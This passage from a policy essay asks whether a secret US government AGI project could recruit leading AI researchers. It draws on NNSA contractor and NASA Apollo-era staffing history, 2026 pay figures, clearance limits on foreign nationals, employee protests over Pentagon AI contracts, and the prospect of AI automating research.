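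Attrition among the NNSA's contractors ranged from 5.3 percent to more than 12 percent between 2018 and 2023, about the same as in the federal government. Retirements made up between a quarter and more than half of departures, depending on the site. Departures rose in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were quitting their jobs. The NNSA let contractors give an extra mid-year raise in 2022, and attrition fell from over 10 percent to about 8 percent the next year. NNSA officials credited the raise, but attrition was also falling in industry and the rest of government.

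Between 80 and 93 percent of outside candidates accepted job offers from 2018 to 2022. Those who declined usually cited pay and benefits, the location or the slow hiring process. These figures leave out people who never applied.

One contractor told GAO that it could compete with private companies on base salary but not on bonuses and stock options. Two sites had used or were considering signing or retention bonuses, but a government-owned laboratory has no shares to give. The contractors also need the NNSA's approval for changes that raise costs, and one said that a decision on pay or benefits could take three to six months. The NNSA aimed for 60 days but did not track how long decisions took.

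The contractors had trouble filling some science and engineering jobs, but GAO gave no separate attrition rate for scientists, so heavy losses in a small field such as AI would not show up in its figures.

Working for a contractor gave laboratory staff some protection in February 2025, when the Energy Department abruptly dismissed a large group of the NNSA's own employees, then recalled most of them within days. The contractors' staff kept their jobs. Since that spring, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 has barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the weapons laboratories unless they have a waiver. Because weapons designers already had to be US citizens, the ban probably matters most for unclassified research, where the laboratories have long recruited from abroad.

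### NASA's special posts

NASA competed for engineers without asking them to work in secret. James Webb, who ran it from 1961 to 1968, recalled that the agency could tell reporters and foreign scientists to "come and bring your camera".

NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), had been losing staff to industry for years. The official history *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) reports that NACA and NASA lost more than 250 mid-level and senior people between January 1955 and early 1960. Their median service was 11 years, and three companies hired 73 of them. The median raise for executives who moved was only $1,000 to $3,000 a year. Many aerospace companies depended on government contracts, so the government often paid the higher salary anyway.

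To help NASA compete, the 1958 act that created it allowed 260 positions exempt from the usual civil service rules. Ten could pay up to $21,000 a year and the rest up to $19,000. Congress raised the number to 290 in June 1960 and to 425 in October 1961, after President Kennedy had committed the country to a Moon landing.

In October 1962 Webb asked for 750 positions. The Bureau of the Budget, which controlled such requests for the White House, refused in July 1963. It told NASA to apply instead for senior civil service posts in science and research, whose number had no fixed limit. By mid-1966 NASA had just over 700 people in the top grades, so the refusal limited its senior staffing less than it might seem.

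Excepted positions seldom made up more than 2 percent of NASA's staff, but they let Webb bring in senior managers quickly. Special pay for newcomers can upset existing staff, a problem NACA had faced when it received its first few such posts in 1949. NACA's leaders gave the posts to their own staff because they expected outside recruits to be less able than their research chiefs, and feared that many of the chiefs would resign if the newcomers earned more.

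NASA hired most other scientists and engineers under civil service rules, which it was able to adapt. From 1962 it had its own entrance examination, which it ran and graded itself and could extend to new specialties. Levine thought no other agency had as much freedom in hiring. In 1961–62, 40 percent of NASA's new scientists and engineers came from elsewhere in the federal government and 32 percent from industry. Two years later, 29 percent came from government and 41 percent from industry. Colleges supplied just under a quarter in both periods. A 1962 law that raised senior civil service salaries may have helped NASA hire from industry.

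NASA also borrowed military officers, 323 of them by the end of 1966. They did not count against NASA's staff ceiling. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who managed the Apollo program, was one of them.

### Contractors and the end of the boom

In 1966 contractors employed 77,400 of the 91,700 scientists and engineers on NASA's programs, or 84 percent, so most of them never had to accept a government salary. The 14,300 whom NASA employed directly spent much of their time directing and checking the contractors' work, which is one reason the agency fought so hard for a small number of senior posts.

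Contractors could expand quickly, and NASA preferred that rises and cuts in employment fall on them rather than on its civil servants. Contractors were not necessarily cheaper. In 1967 federal auditors examined support contracts at two NASA centers and estimated that civil servants could have done the work for 7 percent less at one and 19 percent less at the other. That October the Civil Service Commission's lawyer ruled that some of the contracts were illegal because contractors' staff were in effect doing the jobs of federal employees. NASA won the long court case over its support contracts in 1978.

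The Apollo workforce has a reputation for youth. Writers often repeat that the mission controllers for Apollo 11 averaged 28 years of age. The figure appears to come from an informal count by H. David Reed, a flight dynamics officer who helped monitor the spacecraft's path. It covers a small team in Houston and is weak evidence of the ages of the hundreds of thousands of people who worked on the program.

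About 420,000 people worked directly or indirectly for NASA at the beginning of 1966. By mid-1969, just before Apollo 11 landed in July, that number had fallen by almost half, to 218,000. Much of the development work was over, and Congress and the White House were cutting the budget for later programs. As NASA had intended, most of the jobs lost were at contractors. Between mid-1967 and mid-1969, the total workforce shrank by 29 percent, but NASA's own permanent staff shrank by only 7 percent.

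Even the smaller cut did lasting damage at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which developed the Moon rocket. Civil service rules let people whose jobs were cut take the jobs of less senior staff. Some supervisors ended up working alongside people they had managed, while younger engineers lost their jobs or left for other employers. Turnover among research and development staff tripled in a year. Wernher von Braun, the center's director, thought the worst effect was the breakup of teams that had taken years to develop.

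## Would leading AI researchers accept secrecy and government terms?

No public survey seems to have asked the researchers who help develop the most capable AI models whether they would join a secret government project. The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when some staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic objected to Pentagon pressure for broad rights to use the companies' models. Those staff did not have to apply for clearances, move house or take a pay cut, so the episode is better evidence of how they feel about the military than of what conditions they would accept.

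### Five times the federal maximum

Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 a month on each employee in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026), or about $1.28 million a year. Most federal employees can be paid no more than $253,100 a year, which is a cabinet secretary's official salary (OPM, *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*).

| Average per employee | Yearly amount | Multiple of $253,100 |
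|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff costs, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million | 5.1 |
| Anthropic, the same without equity | about $450,000 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI, equity only, 2025 | $1.5 million | 5.9 |

The Anthropic average covers all 5,300 employees, including sales and office staff, so leading researchers probably earn more. Shares made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in staff costs, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Business Insider. The rest includes payroll taxes and benefits, which the federal limit leaves out, so the gap in cash pay is narrower than the gap in the table. The OpenAI figure, which Fortune (2026) took from the Wall Street Journal, is an average over about 4,000 people. Some OpenAI researchers and engineers also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech.

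A few offers have been far larger. Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. A federal employee on maximum pay would need almost 4,000 years to earn that much. The researcher left after a year. Such offers are a poor guide to what a project would have to pay most of its staff.

A laboratory contractor could pay closer to private-sector rates than a government agency could, but the government usually reimburses pay only up to about half of Anthropic's average.

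The government could afford to pay researchers more if the law let it. At Anthropic's average cost, 300 researchers would come to about $385 million a year. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that keeping hundreds of AI specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for federal budgets. That may be true of a standing team that waits for emergencies, but it seems unlikely for a project to build AGI, because even very generous salaries would be tiny compared with the cost of computing power. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

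A researcher with several million dollars in shares can afford a few years on a government salary. But they might have to sell those shares before joining, and they would usually forfeit any that had not yet vested.

### How many could get a clearance?

Clearances normally go only to citizens, and nobody has published the share of frontier AI researchers who are foreign nationals. Commonly quoted figures tend to measure something else. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security, cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Since almost all foreign nationals were born abroad, their share cannot be much above 70 percent and is probably well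 below it.

Other counts use the country where researchers took their first degree. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that graduates of Chinese universities made up 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022. In 2025 they were still about 35 percent of the American-based authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and graduates of American universities made up no larger a share. A first degree is a fair guide to where someone grew up, but not to their current citizenship.

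The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) recorded citizenship only for new graduates. Nearly half of those earning AI-related PhDs in the United States were not citizens. Some will later naturalize, and others will leave the country.

A citizenship rule would therefore probably exclude about half of leading researchers. Suppose 600 people in the country were good enough for the core team and half were citizens. A project that wanted 300 people would have to hire every one of those citizens. Some of them would have parents or close friends in China, which can delay or prevent a clearance.

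The government can make exceptions if it wants someone badly enough. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when Oppenheimer invited him to Los Alamos in March 1943, and Italy was at war with the United States.

Recent policy has been erratic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign person, even one living in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a license. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access. Reddie (2026) reported that a letter from the commerce secretary let those employees use Mythos 5 again about two weeks later. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but the industry objected and that month's executive order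 did not include the ban.

Just Security recommends a less strict system, based on the one used by companies that handle export-controlled technology. Most foreign staff would need only basic checks. The few who could copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would go through something close to a clearance investigation. This might work for a private company under government supervision, where much of the research would not be classified. It would not help Chinese nationals who might come across weapons data, because government policy is to refuse them licenses.

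Chinese researchers may also dislike the purpose of the project. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had called China a serious security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Yao stayed with an American company, but when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had been at American institutions in 2019, some had gone back to China. A citizens-only project that absorbed the best American laboratories might lead more Chinese researchers to leave.

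### The protests of 2026

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. By 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful" use of their models, including on classified networks, and protesters had less success.

Close to 600 people at Google signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, and the organizers told Bloomberg that hundreds of AI researchers had signed. Google made the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures and was more or less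 the only organized protest, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful".

OpenAI had accepted similar terms after saying it supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some of its staff objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

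Anthropic refused the terms. The Pentagon then labeled it a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court. The company already had military contracts, so the dispute was over limits, not defense work itself. Since management had refused, employees had little to protest, and nobody knows how many would have left if management had agreed.

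As far as outsiders can tell, nearly everyone at Google and OpenAI stayed, but that is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about Google's contract, because the company had never clearly announced it, and that some had not heard of the letter. Google had closed many internal mailing lists after Maven, which made organizing harder, and layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' bargaining power. People who didn't sign the letter may have approved of the contract, disapproved quietly or never thought much about it.

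The protesters objected mostly to how the military might use AI. They pointed out in their letter that Google cannot monitor its models on sealed classified networks, so it would have to trust the Pentagon not to use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Researchers inside a secret project might be better placed to check, which could appeal to some of the protesters, but compartmentalisation could just as easily stop them from finding out how the models were used.

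### Secrecy they already accept

Researchers at the leading companies have already given up much of the openness of academic science. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and most details of its training. Such restrictions have not stopped the industry from hiring, and Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

Outsiders find it harder to judge how tightly the companies control access among their own staff. As late as June 2024, Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that security was "far lower" at smaller AI labs than at giants like Google and Microsoft. Strict internal barriers would therefore be fairly new to many researchers, and those willing to go without publishing might not accept being kept from a colleague's results.

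Company secrecy is also easier to accept than government secrecy. California, where most of the leading AI companies are, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave a company cannot legally take documents or trade secrets, but they keep their general skills and can name the products they worked on. Someone leaving a secret government project might be unable to describe the work at all.

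Strict rules might apply to only a small part of the staff. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full weights of the best models. Only small groups would need to work in extreme isolation. But Nevo was talking about protecting the models. Aschenbrenner also wants to protect the ideas behind them, which everyone who does the research knows, so his project would have to place far more people under the strict rules.

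### Reasons to join and to refuse

Researchers might accept poor terms if they thought the work was urgent, as many did at Los Alamos. A researcher who expected AGI within a year or two, and feared that China would get it first, might do the same. But physicists in 1943 largely agreed on who the enemy was. Many AI researchers come from China, and the Google letter suggests that some others are at least as worried about what their own government would do with AI as they are about China.

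The project might also attract people by having more computing power than anyone else, as the weapons laboratories attracted physicists with accelerators and fast computers. The companies have the computers now, so the government would have to outspend them or take over their data centers.

Some researchers would join to influence safety. They might reason that the project will go ahead with or without them, and that someone careful should be there when its leaders decide how far to trust a new model. Others with the same worries would refuse, because they would expect to speed up a dangerous race and then be overruled by a general. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits, which cannot have reassured researchers who hope to set limits from the inside.

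Colleagues' choices could decide whether a researcher accepts. Many of the Los Alamos recruits arrived in whole research groups, and if a dozen respected people from one company agreed to go, the rest of their team would have less reason to stay. A few prominent refusals could discourage others from going.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. His prediction assumes that startups or large companies still do comparable work. While they do, a researcher can find urgent work, computers, good colleagues and safety research at a private company, and earn several times as much as in government. If the government merged the leading companies or cut off their supply of chips, anyone who refused to join a government program might have to change fields,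 move abroad or retire. More people would probably join in that case, though some unwillingly.

### Leaving researchers in their jobs

The government could avoid most of the hiring by giving secret work to the companies. OpenAI is preparing for more of this work and has advertised for a manager to oversee sealed facilities and "special access programs", which have tighter controls than ordinary classified work. The advertisement, *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, offers a salary of $158,000 to $225,000 plus equity. The top of that range exceeds the highest General Schedule salary, even without the equity. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility and a current polygraph.

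None of this means that OpenAI's researchers have agreed to work in secret. A few cleared engineers can install a finished model on a classified network without the people who built it ever entering a SCIF. Developing the next model in secret would be a much bigger change, because it would involve the researchers themselves.

Company contracts benefit from inertia, since someone who would never apply to the NSA may stay in their job when their employer takes on classified work, as most of Google's staff did. The company would still have to find other work for foreign nationals and anyone who failed or refused vetting. The loss could be serious if those people had led important teams.

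Researchers could also serve temporarily, as professors have long done at the NSA. LawAI examined how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis and found problems with all three of the most promising hiring routes. One lets the government and the expert's employer share the cost, but excludes for-profit companies. Another is open to company staff, but bars them from work that regular employees already do. The third puts fewer limits on the work, but provides no way to share costs. Even these fast routes usually take three to six months. Rules on drug use may also deter or disqualify people, especially those from Silicon Valley, and many would be reluctant to sell their shares for a short posting.

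LawAI's main proposal is a reserve corps of experts who would get their clearances in advance and train together, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The corps could investigate a stolen model or test a dangerous one, but it is less suited to building AGI, which would take years of continuous work. AI researchers would also return to companies that could profit from what they had learned, unlike the professors who spend a summer at the NSA and go back to a university. The government might therefore be reluctant to share secrets with these researchers, and their companies might not want to release their best people during a crisis.

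The government could also use the law to direct companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within a day, without hiring anyone. But the order only stopped people from using models that already existed. A law can close a data center or force a company to accept a contract, but it is much less useful for getting good ideas from reluctant researchers.

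### If AI does more of the research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026) reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic does not pay itself list prices, and the total covers everything employees do with Claude, so it roughly indicates how much they rely on Claude but does not measure how many researchers Claude replaces. Mowshowitz reads the company's stock market filing as a bet on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI.

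If the bet succeeds, a project might need only 30 researchers, rather than the few hundred Aschenbrenner expected. It would be much easier to find 30 suitable citizens who would accept secrecy, and Congress might be more willing to exempt so few people from the pay rules. A small team would also have fewer people who could leak.

So far Anthropic has kept hiring as its use of AI has soared, though many of the new employees are not researchers and its business has grown enormously. Automation could also make the remaining researchers harder to recruit. If 30 people could direct the work of thousands of AI agents, each would be worth far more to a private company than a researcher is today. Anthropic's staff costs were only 15 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it could afford to offer much more. A government project that small would also suffer more from each departure,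 and it would need the models that do the research, which for now belong to the companies.
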